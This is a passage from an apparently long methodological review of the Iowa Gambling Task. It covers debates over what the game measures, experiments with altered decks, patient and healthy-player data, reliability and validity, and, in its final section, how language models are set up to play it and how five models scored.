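Even if one model clearly fit players' choices best, that would not prove that they think the way it describes. Ligneul generated artificial choices from each model and checked whether that model fit them best. Expectancy-valence, the decay version of prospect valence learning and the new model mostly passed. For the other three, at least one measure ranked a wrong model above the one that had produced the data. Ligneul adds that no model can remove the link between risk and losses that is built into the decks,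 and advises researchers specifically interested in loss aversion to use a different task.

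## Experiments that altered the task or questioned the players

To find out why a player scores badly, some researchers stopped the game to ask players what they knew. Others changed the decks or the player's state of mind in a way that should affect the score if a particular explanation is right.

### What players know, and when

The Iowa group reported the first study of players' knowledge in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). Healthy people and ventromedial patients played the game while the researchers measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating and is a rough sign of emotional arousal. The researchers stopped the game after 20 cards and then after every ten, and each time asked players to say everything they knew about what was going on and to describe how they felt about the game.

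Healthy players began to voice a hunch about the decks around card 50, on average. Most could eventually explain which decks were good and bad, typically by about card 80. According to the Iowa group, the healthy players had started to favour the good decks before they had any hunch. By then they had also started to show a stronger skin response in the five seconds before a risky choice. The patients never developed this response, and several kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which ones were bad. The researchers concluded that unconscious biases guide people's choices before conscious knowledge does, and took this as support for the somatic marker hypothesis.

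That conclusion depends on whether the questions brought out everything the players knew. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, argued that such open questions miss a good deal, because people may leave out beliefs they still consider tentative. They put the original questions to 20 undergraduates and a detailed questionnaire to another 20, stopping the game at the same points as before. The questionnaire asked players to rate each deck, to name the one they would choose if they had to keep to it, and to estimate each deck's average net result. It also asked how much each deck paid, how many cards in ten carried a loss, and how large the average loss was. From the last three answers the researchers calculated a second estimate:

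calculated net = win per card − (losses in ten cards / 10) × average loss

If a player said that deck A paid $100 per card and that five cards in ten cost an average of $250, the net calculated from those answers would be −$25 per card, which is correct even if the player had never worked it out.

Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as a card from one of the two decks with the best average results in the player's own experience so far. Someone who returns to deck B after five straight wins of $100 is choosing well by this standard, although the card lowers the net score.

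At every pause in the game, starting at card 20, most players showed on every measure that they knew one of their two best decks was the best. In general, more players knew this than acted on it. Nearly all of those who chose well gave their highest rating to one of the two best decks. The few exceptions were a player who chose at random for much of the game and a handful of choices in the first 30 cards. Only one other player ever rated the decks correctly and chose well when neither of her numerical estimates supported the choice, and her verbal explanations showed that she knew enough to make it.

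The group that heard the original questions reproduced the statistically significant results of 1997, so the new questions probably account for the difference. Maia and McClelland also point out that the original data lacked statistically significant support for the most striking claim of 1997, that players make good choices before they have even a hunch.

Maia and McClelland acknowledge that being able to report something does not prove that a player used it to choose. They suggested occupying players' working memory with a second task, which should do little harm if unconscious knowledge guides their choices. In *Disadvantageous Deck Selection in the Iowa Gambling Task*, Hawthorne and Pierce (2015) later had some players monitor numbers during the game. These players chose deck B more often than players without a second task, and were less aware of how much each card won or lost. Keeping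 track of amounts therefore seems to take attention, although some unconscious learning could still happen too.

### The Iowa group's reply

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, accepted that players know more than the 1997 questions revealed. They denied that this undermined the hypothesis, because it concerns whether an emotional signal is present, and it allows players to be conscious of the facts. Their best argument is that patients who know which decks are bad show neither the skin response nor the good choices, though they should show both if that knowledge produces them. But these results are also compatible with Maia and McClelland's earlier explanation, that the brain damage might cut the connection from knowledge to behaviour and to the body's reactions.

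The two groups also disagreed about timing. The Iowa group held that the skin responses began too early for knowledge to have caused them. In a rejoinder, Maia and McClelland (2005) reexamined their data using the Iowa group's own definition of knowledge, which was knowing that C and D were the good decks. By card 50, at least 80% of players knew this on every measure. In the 1997 study, there was no significant evidence of stronger skin responses to the bad decks before about that point, so players may have been reacting to what they already knew.

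The skin response may also reflect uncertainty. Decks A and B are more variable than C and D, which might be enough to make a player sweat more before choosing them. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues (2002), who altered the game so that the good decks were more variable. Players responded more strongly before choosing a good deck, and still chose the good decks more often. The Iowa group suggested that the response in this version reflected a positive feeling. But if the same response can accompany both good and bad decks, players need another signal to distinguish them, and Maia and McClelland note that nobody had found one.

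The 2004 study did not measure skin conductance, so it could not directly compare the timing of knowledge and bodily responses. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both in the same players, questioning them after every ten cards. Players learned to choose well after they gained knowledge of the decks, and no difference in bodily response preceded that learning.

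The claim that healthy players choose well before they know why now has little support. The Iowa group's observation about patients has better support, because someone can know which decks lose money and still choose them. A low score therefore does not show that a player failed to learn, and a tester who wants to rule that out has to ask the player which decks lose money. The wider hypothesis is still in dispute. The review *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports the view of the hypothesis's defenders that none of the criticisms is fatal, while *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats it as a weakened version of a nineteenth-century theory with major flaws.

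### Dealing the same cards in a different order

Maia and McClelland also questioned the idea that the patients are "myopic" about the future. Players in this game receive each penalty as soon as they draw the card, so no choice has a delayed penalty. Because C and D pay more on average, even a player who cared only about the next card would do better to take it from one of them. Maia and McClelland proposed that the patients instead have trouble with reversal learning, which the game requires because A and B look good at first and players have to give them up later.

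Simpler experiments had already suggested this. Rolls and colleagues (1994) showed patients with damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes one of two patterns at a time on a touch screen. The patients won points by touching one pattern and not touching the other, until the researchers reversed the rule. They could say that the rule had changed, but did not adjust their behaviour. Fellows and Farah (2003) found that patients with damage confined to the ventromedial region learned a simple rule normally and had difficulty only when it reversed. In both studies, patients who were worse at reversal also tended to have more trouble in daily life. This is some evidence of criterion validity for reversal tasks, but not for the gambling game.

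Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, then tested the explanation on the gambling game itself. They compared ventromedial patients with patients who had damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region higher up and further to the side that is important for working memory. Both groups did badly on the original game. They also used a version with the same cards in a different order, so that decks A and B no longer looked better at the start. For example, if the $1,250 penalty in deck B came on the second card, a player would be $1,050 down after two cards instead of $800 up after eight.

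On the reordered game, the ventromedial patients' overall performance was indistinguishable from that of healthy players. Fellows and Farah concluded that a deficit in reversal learning largely explained these patients' low scores on the original game, but not the dorsolateral patients' low scores.

This is the most direct evidence against attributing the patients' low scores to recklessness. The reordered decks offer the same large wins and the same long-run losses as the originals. A player drawn to big wins, or indifferent to losing money in the end, should do badly on both.

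Practice seems unlikely to explain the result, even if the patients had already played the original game. *Failure to learn from repeated mistakes* (2012) followed people who played the game repeatedly over six years, and found that ventromedial patients remained impaired while people without brain damage improved considerably. The patients may also have had a smaller remaining deficit that the comparison between groups could not detect.

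The result is less informative about why the patients have trouble with reversal. The Iowa group replied that giving up a choice that used to pay requires a "stop" signal, which is itself a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland pointed to a more direct route, from the ventromedial cortex to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Damage to the parts of the striatum that receive these signals also impairs reversal. They added that patients without somatic markers should have had trouble with the reordered game too, but conceded that none of this disproves the hypothesis.

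The Iowa group also objected that many ventromedial patients do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, even though it requires them to abandon a rule that used to work. Maia and McClelland answered that the sorting test requires a different kind of change. In a reversal task, the same options swap values, so the one that won points now loses them. In the sorting test, the player has to stop sorting by one feature, such as colour, and start sorting by another, such as shape. This ability, called set-shifting, depends on a different part of the prefrontal cortex. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence of ability on the other, although both might seem to measure "rigidity".

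The results from dorsolateral patients complicate the original 1994 finding that patients with damage outside the ventromedial region scored like healthy people. In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues agreed that dorsolateral damage also lowers scores, and attributed this to problems with working memory and other cognitive processes. This weakens the discriminant evidence for the game, because a low score can come from poor memory as well as from whatever is wrong in ventromedial patients.

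### Why healthy players like deck B

A third set of experiments concerns how often each deck produces a loss. In *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, Lin, Chiu and colleagues (2007) drew attention to reports that healthy players often prefer deck B to the good decks C or D, a pattern they call the "prominent deck B phenomenon". They observed that most studies hid this pattern by adding decks A and B together.

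In *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, Chiu and Lin (2007) raised a similar doubt about deck C. Deck C produces net losses much less often than deck A, so someone who prefers C may have noticed that it makes more money, or may just dislike losing often. Chiu and Lin therefore modified the game to match the two decks on how often they produce gains and losses.

The most informative experiment used the clinical version, in which the bad decks get steadily worse and the good decks steadily better. In *Reexamining the Validity and Reliability of the Clinical Version*, Lin, Song and colleagues (2013) had 72 university students play three games of 100 cards, with breaks of a few minutes, and told them each time that the rules had not changed. The table shows the average number of cards they took from each deck, calculated from the reported differences between decks. The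 last column is the number of cards from the decks with rare losses minus the number from the decks with frequent losses, (B + D) − (A + C).

| Game | A | B | C | D | Net score | Rare-loss score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18.7 | 30.5 | 23.0 | 27.8 | +1.6 | +16.6 |
| Second | 15.2 | 26.1 | 26.5 | 32.2 | +17.4 | +16.7 |
| Third | 13.5 | 22.2 | 30.9 | 33.4 | +28.6 | +11.1 |

The standard test consists of only the first game. In that game, the students' average net score was about what random choices would produce, even though they clearly favoured the two decks with rare losses. After excluding variation explained by other effects, loss frequency explained 39% of the variation in their choices and expected value explained 1%. By the third game, these figures were 12% and 37%.

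Lin and colleagues conclude that loss frequency guides players first and expected value later. In the second game, however, the average net score rose by about 16 points while the average preference for rare losses stayed the same. This suggests a slightly different account, in which the students learned which decks made money but at first still preferred decks that seldom penalised them.

Deck B's early run of wins can't fully explain its popularity. A student who took 30 cards from it drew three penalties, of $1,250, $1,500 and $1,750. The students still took significantly more cards from B than from C in the last 20 cards of the first game.

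According to the publisher's manual for the clinical version, healthy people may take nearly as many cards from deck B as impaired people do. For players of the students' age and education, the manual therefore treats deck B as a problem only above 38 cards. Lin and colleagues classified the same 72 students by the manual's limits and by a simpler standard of 25 cards per deck, the number expected by chance. Thirty-nine students counted as good decision-makers on all four decks under the manual's limits, but only eight did under the chance standard. The researchers caution that the sample was small and that they did not screen the students for psychiatric conditions.

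Other studies have found much the same pattern. In *Is the Clinical Version of the Iowa Gambling Task Relevant* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2019), loss frequency clearly affected the choices of 38 healthy people, while expected value had no significant effect. Players of the original game in *Individual Differences and Decision Making* took more cards from B and D than from A and C. Chiu and colleagues cite a cross-cultural review in which 58 of 86 articles fit this explanation.

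Chiu and colleagues also reanalysed the 2004 data on players' knowledge, counting each deck separately. Players who heard the original questions took an average of 14.4 cards from A and 27.0 from B, while those who were given the detailed questionnaire took 14.5 and 22.0. Chiu and colleagues argue that neither unconscious emotion nor conscious knowledge can explain why players treated two equally bad decks so differently. They suggest that the detailed questionnaire alerted players to the danger of deck B, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Both groups also took more cards from the good decks than from the bad ones, so although the reanalysis shows that players avoided A much more than B, it does not show that they ignored long-run value.

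### The Soochow Gambling Task

In the original game, one good deck and one bad deck have rare losses, so a player who prefers rare losses can end up with almost any score. The Soochow Gambling Task, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2008, removes this overlap. Most cards in its bad decks win, but a few lose a large amount, and the good decks reverse this pattern. A player who follows expected value should therefore choose the opposite decks from one who avoids frequent losses.

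A player who is only trying to get away from losses may look reckless. Suppose that four in five cards win in the bad decks and four in five lose in the good decks, in random order. Someone who stays with each deck until it produces a loss, then moves to the next, will take an average of five cards per visit to a bad deck and 1.25 per visit to a good one. About 80 cards in 100 will come from the bad decks, for a net score of about −60.

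According to Lin and colleagues (2013), Chiu and colleagues showed that players tend to stay with a deck after a gain and switch after a loss. Lin and colleagues also describe a study in which Upton and colleagues gave both games to opiate users and healthy people. In both games, both groups were more sensitive to how often a deck lost than to its expected value.

Neglecting rare but large losses could itself matter for safety, since serious accidents are often rare. But it is a different disposition from enjoying risk, and the standard net score does not isolate either one.

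### Mood

*In the winning mood* (De Vries, Holland and Witteman, 2008) examined the effect of players' mood instead of changing the decks. The researchers expected people in a good mood to rely more on their feelings about the decks, and so to move towards the good ones sooner. Whether players reported their mood or the researchers induced it, those in a positive mood showed a stronger early preference for the good decks than those in a negative mood.

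Induced moods are more useful evidence than reported ones, because people who report being cheerful may differ from others in lasting ways. The effect suggests that a score partly reflects how someone feels on the day. It does not show how mood influences choices, since a good mood might also change how much players explore or how closely they attend to penalties. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Suhr and Tsanadis that linked poor scores to negative emotional states, but say that a later study from the same laboratory was inconsistent with it.

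### Changing one feature at a time

These experiments all vary the feature that one explanation depends on to see whether the score changes. This works best when the rival explanations predict no change or a change in the opposite direction, as in the Soochow game. It works less well when one change brings others with it. For example, reordering the cards removed the early appeal of the bad decks but also let players see the large penalties sooner, so someone who was merely slow to learn would have had more of the game left in which to benefit.

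Testing a second group of players can help separate such effects. Patients with ventromedial damage and patients with dorsolateral damage both did badly on the original game, but Fellows and Farah could trace most of the difficulty to reversal learning only in the ventromedial group. Scores on the original game alone would not have revealed this difference.

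## Patients, healthy players and agreement with other tests

Most studies of the Iowa Gambling Task compare people's scores on the unaltered game. These comparisons can show whether patients do worse than healthy players, what a normal score is, and whether a person scores similarly when tested again. They can also show whether scores agree with other tests and with how people behave outside the laboratory.

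### People with brain injuries

Moore and colleagues combined 25 studies that compared a total of 994 people who had acquired a brain injury, for instance through an accident or a stroke, with 1,194 controls. The injured people's net scores were on average 0.57 standard deviations lower (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.82). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen injured person would score below a randomly chosen control about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

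The two groups did equally well on the first block of 20 cards. The injured people fell 0.28 standard deviations behind in the second block and stayed 0.31 to 0.49 behind for the rest of the game. Each card shows its win immediately, so someone with an unusually strong preference for large wins should stand out in the first block. A gap that opens later suggests the groups respond differently to losses, but it doesn't show whether the injured people had learned which decks lose.

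The overall difference may also be overestimated. Smaller studies reported larger differences, which can happen when small studies that find little or no difference go unpublished. After Moore and colleagues corrected for this, the estimated difference fell to 0.20 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. Such corrections are imprecise when studies vary as much as these do, so the true difference could be well above or below 0.20.

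The gap was 0.93 standard deviations for injuries without an external cause, such as strokes, and 0.49 for medically confirmed injuries from accidents and falls. People whose head injuries were only self-reported scored about the same as controls, perhaps because many of the injuries were mild or because people misremembered them.

Moore and colleagues also wanted to test whether low scores are specific to ventromedial damage, but found too little data. Individual studies conflict on this, as the average net scores from three of them show.

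| Study | Group | People | Average net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardoso and colleagues | Stroke in the frontal lobes | 9 | −16.4 |
| | Stroke in the cerebellum | 9 | +3.8 |
| | Healthy | 18 | +23.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Ventromedial damage | 27 | −2.0 |
| | Dorsolateral damage | 29 | +2.9 |
| | Healthy | 32 | +11.4 |
| Besnard and colleagues | Prefrontal damage | 15 | +36.5 |
| | Healthy | 30 | +25.5 |

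People with strokes in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, also scored worse than healthy people. In the study by Wang and colleagues, only the ventromedial group differed significantly from the healthy group. But the dorsolateral group's average was closer to the ventromedial group's than to the healthy group's, so the study is weak evidence that the two kinds of damage have different effects. Besnard and colleagues found no deficit.

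Even a large and specific difference between patients and healthy players would not show what the game measures. Shoe size and spelling tests both separate six-year-olds from twelve-year-olds very well, but shoe size doesn't measure spelling. Buelow, Moore and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cognitive chicken or the emotional egg* that brain injuries often impair attention, memory and processing speed. Any of these impairments could lower a score on a game that requires people to keep track of four decks. To attribute the gap to poor judgement about risk, researchers would have to rule out the other differences between the groups. The experiment with reordered decks controlled for one of these differences, reversal learning, and most of the ventromedial patients' deficit disappeared.

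### What healthy players score

A low score is a sign of a disorder only if healthy people rarely get low scores. Piper, Mueller and colleagues (2016) report in *Evaluation of the validity of the Psychology Experiment Building Language tests* that 37% of the healthy controls in the Iowa group's own 2002 study of addiction scored in the range of the ventromedial patients. Suppose a clinic tests 100 people, 10 of whom have the patients' deficit, and all 10 score in that range. At the 37% rate, about 33 of the other 90 will too, so fewer than a quarter of the low scores will come from people with the deficit.

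Piper and colleagues gave the game to university students and found even more low scores. On the commercial clinical version, 11 of 24 students took more cards from the losing decks than from the profitable ones. On a free version modelled on the 1994 game, 13 of 19 did. These samples are small, but two earlier studies of students reported similar figures, about 70%. Piper and colleagues thought their typical student played more like E.V.R., the best-known patient in the 1994 study, than like a typical healthy player from that study.

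On the commercial version, the students' average standardised score was 47, close to the norm of 50, although nearly half of them preferred the losing decks. Such play therefore seems to be fairly ordinary under the publisher's norms. This makes the test less likely to label healthy people as impaired, but a normal standardised score therefore doesn't show that someone learned to choose well.

*Performance of healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* (2013) used two literature reviews and eight data sets to examine three assumptions behind the usual interpretation of scores: that healthy people learn to prefer the good decks, that they all play in much the same way, and that they explore first and then settle on the most profitable decks. All three may be wrong, because healthy people often preferred decks with rare losses, differed widely in how they played, and did not show a steady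 decline in deck switching during the game.

Average scores also vary greatly between healthy groups. In the studies that Moore and colleagues combined, the control groups' average net scores ranged from −3.5 to +31.9. The largest control group, of 1,547 students, averaged +1.1, about what random choices would produce. The same language model could therefore score above or below "the human average", depending on which group is used for comparison.

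This variation also weakens some of the comparisons with patients. Six of the papers in the meta-analysis had no control group, so Moore and colleagues borrowed controls from other studies, usually in the same country. In one of these papers, 29 people with traumatic brain injuries averaged +17.3. They appear unimpaired compared with the borrowed controls, who averaged +5.3, but would have appeared impaired compared with several of the other control groups.

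Some of the variation may come from how researchers run the game. In *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task*, Bull, Tippett and Addis (2015) gave 50 healthy people a close copy of the Iowa group's computer version. Over the first 100 cards, the players had high net scores and preferred the good decks, much as the Iowa group had reported, and they improved further over another 100. Overman and Pierce's (2013) review, *Iowa Gambling Task with non-clinical participants*, found that people score higher when they turn over real cards while watching the game on a screen than when they use the screen alone.

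These results partly defend the original findings, since healthy people may score poorly because the test departed from the original procedure. But if turning over a physical card raises a person's score, the score depends on something other than their attitude to risk. That also makes it harder to know which human results to compare with a language model's, since the model can only play a text version.

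### Taking the test twice

Sullivan-Toole and colleagues list earlier studies in which the usual score correlated at .36 to .61 between two attempts on the same day, but at only .27 to .35 between attempts two or three weeks apart.

Their own study, with a month between attempts, also shows how to improve on these figures. They estimated the proportion of good cards and the five parameters of the outcome-representation learning model separately for each session and then for both sessions together. The table shows the correlations between sessions.

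| Measure | Sessions estimated separately | Sessions estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion of good cards | .37 | .41 |
| Five model parameters | .36 to .65 | .64 to .82 |

The model's parameters were consistently more stable than the simple score only when the researchers estimated both sessions together. Joint estimation barely improved the stability of the simple score.

The improved figures are still uncertain because they come from only 50 players. The estimate for the reward learning rate was .73, with a plausible range of .44 to .99. Buelow and colleagues cite a guideline that a clinical measure needs a correlation above .75. Only two of the five parameters meet it. They describe the player's tendency to stick with earlier choices and how quickly the player forgets those choices, not how the player responds to winning or losing money.

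Changing the game can also make scores more stable. In the original, taking a card from a good deck also means not taking one from a bad deck, so the score mixes attraction to good decks with avoidance of bad ones. The newer play-or-pass version measures these tendencies separately by highlighting one deck at a time and letting the player take a card from it or pass.

Haynes, Haines and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of the play-or-pass version of the Iowa Gambling Task*, gave this version to 49 students, 39 of whom returned about a month later. How often students played on good decks correlated at .69 between sessions, and how often they played on bad decks at .49. The parameters of an adapted outcome-representation model correlated at .59 to .67. The simple good-deck measure was at least as stable as the model's parameters, which suggests that better task design can achieve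 some of what complex statistics do. The students played on good decks more often in the second session (83%, up from 77%), so practice still affected their scores.

More stable scores did not have a clearer meaning. Haynes and colleagues compared six measures from the game with 13 questionnaire scores for mood, sensitivity to reward and punishment, and symptoms of anxiety and depression. Four of the 78 correlations were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. One of the four linked faster learning from punishment to a stronger desire for fun and new rewards, which is hard to explain. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues had found links between two parameters of the original game and symptoms of depression, but they described the analysis as exploratory and had not predicted the links.

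### Agreement with other tests

If the game measures willingness to take risks, people who choose the losing decks should also take more risks on other tests. The most common comparison is with the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which the player earns money by pumping up a simulated balloon and loses it if the balloon bursts. Buelow and colleagues report that some studies found correlations between decision tasks, including these two, but that most found weak correlations or none.

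A factor analysis sorts tests into groups whose scores tend to rise and fall together. Moore and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis in which the gambling game did not group with the balloon task or the Columbia Card Task, where the player decides how many cards to turn over. They take this as a sign that the game measures a different part of decision-making. If so, the scores can't all measure a single trait called risk-taking. Researchers need to say beforehand which tests should agree. Otherwise, they can present a high correlation as convergent validity and a low one as discriminant validity, and no result will count against the test.

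The broadest single study of such tests, *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017), left out the gambling game but included the other two. In it, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 completed 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two came from questionnaires about attitudes, such as general willingness to take risks. Eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling, and nine came from behavioural tasks, most of which paid real money. The table shows the average correlations.

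| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Attitude questionnaires with each other | .20 |
| Reports of risky activities with each other | .18 |
| Behavioural tasks with each other | .08 |
| Attitude questionnaires with reports of risky activities | .13 |
| Attitude questionnaires with behavioural tasks | .06 |
| Reports of risky activities with behavioural tasks | .03 |

Frey and colleagues also ranked participants from most to least risk-taking on each behavioural task. The rankings from different tasks agreed hardly more than random rankings would. People who pumped the balloon further than most were not much more likely than others to choose the riskier lottery.

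The self-reports were more consistent than the tasks. Frey and colleagues found a general factor, a single tendency that partly explained people's answers on many attitude questionnaires and their reports of risky activities, but explained little or nothing of how they behaved on the tasks. The only tasks that had something in common were those that asked people to choose between lotteries. Among 109 people who returned after six months, the general factor correlated at .85 between sessions, and the behavioural tasks at .46 on average.

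Questionnaires could agree with one another simply because someone who likes to think of themselves as bold may exaggerate on all of them. Campbell and Fiske's definition of validity calls for agreement between different methods, and reports of smoking or gambling are still self-reports. Frey and colleagues respond with evidence from research on impulsivity, where descriptions by people who knew the participants correlated at about .5 with the participants' descriptions of themselves, but at only about .1 with behavioural tasks. The questionnaires therefore probably measure more than self-image, although friends may partly rely on what a person says about themselves.

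Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, reached a similar result with 358 measures and 579,114 people. The average correlation was .41 among attitude questionnaires and .20 among behavioural tasks. Correlations between different kinds of measure were around .1 or lower. After allowing for changes in people over time, they estimated a reliability of .61 for the questionnaires and .25 for the tasks.

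### Is unreliability to blame?

An unreliable test can't agree strongly with anything. Zech, Waltmann and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring self-regulation in everyday life*, use this to defend behavioural tasks, and give the standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

In their example, working memory and drinking have a true correlation of .8. If the memory task has a reliability of .31, a typical value for such tasks, the observed correlation can be at most .8 × √.31, or about .44. By the same formula, a gambling score with a reliability of .37 could not correlate above .61 with anything, even a perfect measure of recklessness.

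In the averages from Bagaïni and colleagues, behavioural tasks have a reliability of .25, so two tasks could correlate at .25 at most. The observed average of .20 is close to that limit. A task and a questionnaire, which has a reliability of .61, could reach √(.61 × .25), or .39, but the observed correlations are around .1 or lower. Low reliability might therefore account for much of the weak agreement among tasks in these data, but it doesn't explain why tasks and questionnaires agree so little.

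Other evidence is less favourable to the tasks. In the data from Frey and colleagues, the tasks were reliable enough to correlate at about .46, but their average correlation was .08. The gap between tasks and self-reports remained after the researchers corrected every correlation for unreliability. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well the measures agreed. Agreement depended much more on whether two measures were of the same kind and concerned the same area of life, such as health or investment.

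Frey and colleagues suggest that people work out a preference on the spot in each task, based on its particular rules and presentation. A questionnaire about risk in general may instead prompt them to recall similar events from their own lives each time they answer it. The tasks may also pay too little to reveal how people treat serious risks, although questionnaires pay nothing for any particular answer and still agree better with one another.

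Differences in ability may add to the disagreement. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig, 2023) compared measures of risk preference with working memory and skill with numbers in two large data sets. People with higher ability reported being slightly more willing to take risks. On behavioural tasks, the correlation between ability and risk-taking averaged zero but varied greatly from task to task. This could happen if some tasks reward risk and others reward caution. People who are good at working out the odds would then look bold on some tasks and cautious on others, even if their taste for risk were the same. In the Iowa Gambling Task, the steadier decks pay more, so high ability would look like caution.

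### Behaviour outside the laboratory

For predicting harm, a test's criterion validity matters more than its agreement with other tests. Zech and colleagues cite a study in which 22 questionnaires modestly predicted outcomes in people's lives, while 37 measures from behavioural tasks did not predict them at all. They also cite a review which concluded that decision-making tasks may not be enough to predict drug use.

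There is less evidence about the gambling game. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis did not examine whether people with low scores also make risky decisions in daily life. Few studies have examined this in people with brain injuries, and most have looked at other groups, such as people who use drugs. The 1994 results can't establish the link either, because the researchers chose patients already known for bad decisions.

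### The case for the game

Buelow and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still think the game is useful in clinics. They suggest that decision-making may be a family of abilities, like the broader set of skills called executive functions. Some tasks would then depend mainly on reasoning and others more on emotion, so their scores would not necessarily agree. They point out that, as this view predicts, scores on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test correlate with some of the tasks that depend on reasoning but not with the gambling game.

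A result from Zech and colleagues also fits this view. In 488 people with alcohol use disorder, willingness to gamble for a gain and willingness to gamble to avoid a loss formed separate factors, even though the same smartphone game measured both. But if decision-making consists of several abilities, a single net score that combines them is hard to defend. A clinician could use a low score as a sign that something is wrong, but would need other evidence to identify the problem.

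The game's main practical advantage is that, according to Buelow and colleagues, it is the only behavioural decision task with published norms for interpreting patients' scores. It may also help identify patients like E.V.R., whose problems ordinary tests miss. Buelow and colleagues also cited a then-unpublished meta-analysis by Moore and colleagues to support using the game after brain injury. In the published version, Moore and colleagues are more cautious and advise clinicians to consider the game's weaknesses as a measure before adding it to a set of tests.

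Better scoring is the most promising part of the defence. When Zech and colleagues estimated two sessions of their risk-taking game together, its reliability rose from .52–.65 to .73–.80. Buelow and colleagues hope that modelling players will also reveal processes that different tasks share, such as sensitivity to losses, even when total scores disagree.

Clinicians do not yet have a good way to use the game to track a patient's recovery, because practice may improve the patient's score on a second attempt, even more than a year later. Using a different decision task the second time would avoid this, but only if its results agreed closely with the game's, and Buelow and colleagues know of no task that meets this condition.

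## Language models playing the Iowa Gambling Task

Researchers give language models the Iowa Gambling Task by describing the game in text and converting the models' written answers into card choices. How they do this can affect the score as much as which model they test.

### Turning the cards into text

Li and colleagues compared five models with 120 people and presented the four decks as treasure chests. The models first received standing instructions: every chest gives a reward and may also carry a penalty, the player starts with a loan of 2,000 points, and the aim is to finish with as many points as possible. The instructions included a hint that some chests are worse than others and that the player should avoid the bad ones.

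In each round, the model receives a list of all its earlier choices with their rewards and penalties, its current total, and a request to choose again. It must reply in a fixed format, giving a reason and then a number from 1 to 4. A program extracts the number, looks up the next result for that chest and adds it to the list, which contains 79 results by round 80.

Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *mini-psych-agent*, write this loop as four steps that fit any task of this kind:

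context: c_t = C(I, o_t, m_t, A_t)

reply: u_t ~ π(· | c_t)

choice: a_t = parse(u_t)

memory: M_{t+1} = U(M_t, e_t)

Here I stands for the instructions, o_t for the latest observation, A_t for the allowed choices and π for the model. M_t is everything the harness has stored, m_t is the part the model sees, and e_t is the record of the round just played. The model does not change during the game. It can learn about the decks only from the text it receives, so the harness limits what it can learn.

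Cao and colleagues compare five kinds of memory: none, the full history, the last six rounds, the six most relevant rounds, and written summaries of earlier play. If a model playing the Iowa Gambling Task with a six-round memory left deck B after losing $1,250, it would have no record of the loss seven rounds later. If it then went back to deck B, it might look reckless because the harness had dropped the loss from its memory.

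Researchers also have to decide how to handle answers that don't fit the format. If they repeat the prompt until the model gives a valid choice, the game can continue, but the final score doesn't show how often the model failed to follow the instructions.

Some studies avoid these problems with replay, in which a model reads someone else's game and predicts each choice, so it never faces the consequences of its own choices. When Cao and colleagues replayed a simulated human player's games in four tasks, the models' choices differed from that player's 43% to 53% of the time. A net score requires the model to play its own game, as models did in the three main studies below.

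Two other studies use the Iowa Gambling Task's name more loosely. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026), a small model reads that earlier travellers came to harm on a blue path and arrived safely on a red one, then picks a path. The description reveals which path is safe, so the model has nothing to learn by trial and error. In *BioLLMAgent*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model play the game in a given persona. They average its choices over all rounds and add the result as a fixed preference to a learning model fitted to human data, so any learning in the combined system comes from the fitted model.

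### Five models and 120 people

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all since replaced by newer models. Each model played 120 games of 80 rounds, and 120 students in China played one game each. All five models had higher net scores than the students, by 1.1 standard deviations for GPT-4o and by 2.0 to 2.5 for the others.

The table shows which decks they chose in the last ten rounds and the average fitted values of two parameters from the decay version of the prospect valence learning model. Retention is the share of a deck's old value that carries over each round.

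| Player | Deck C | Deck D | C and D together | Retention (A) | Loss aversion (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 29% | 62% | 0.71 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 44% | 71% | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 88% | 97% | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 57% | 97% | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| o4-mini | 80% | 15% | 96% | 0.90 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 39% | 97% | 0.98 | 1.87 |

By the end of the game, four of the five models were choosing good decks almost every time. A tester can't tell which players are more cautious when most of them score near the maximum.

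The students and the models also did the task under different conditions. Li and colleagues say that both groups received the same instructions, but the students' introductory screen did not mention the loan, and it described each chest as holding either a reward or a penalty. More importantly, the students saw only the latest result and their running total, while the models had a complete written record. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from having that record.

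The 120 games are also more like repeated measurements of one player than measurements of 120 different players. The standard deviation of the retention parameter was 0.13 among the students but 0.001 across DeepSeek-R1's games, although the statistical method exaggerates this contrast by pulling similar games towards a common value.

### Did the models care about penalty frequency?

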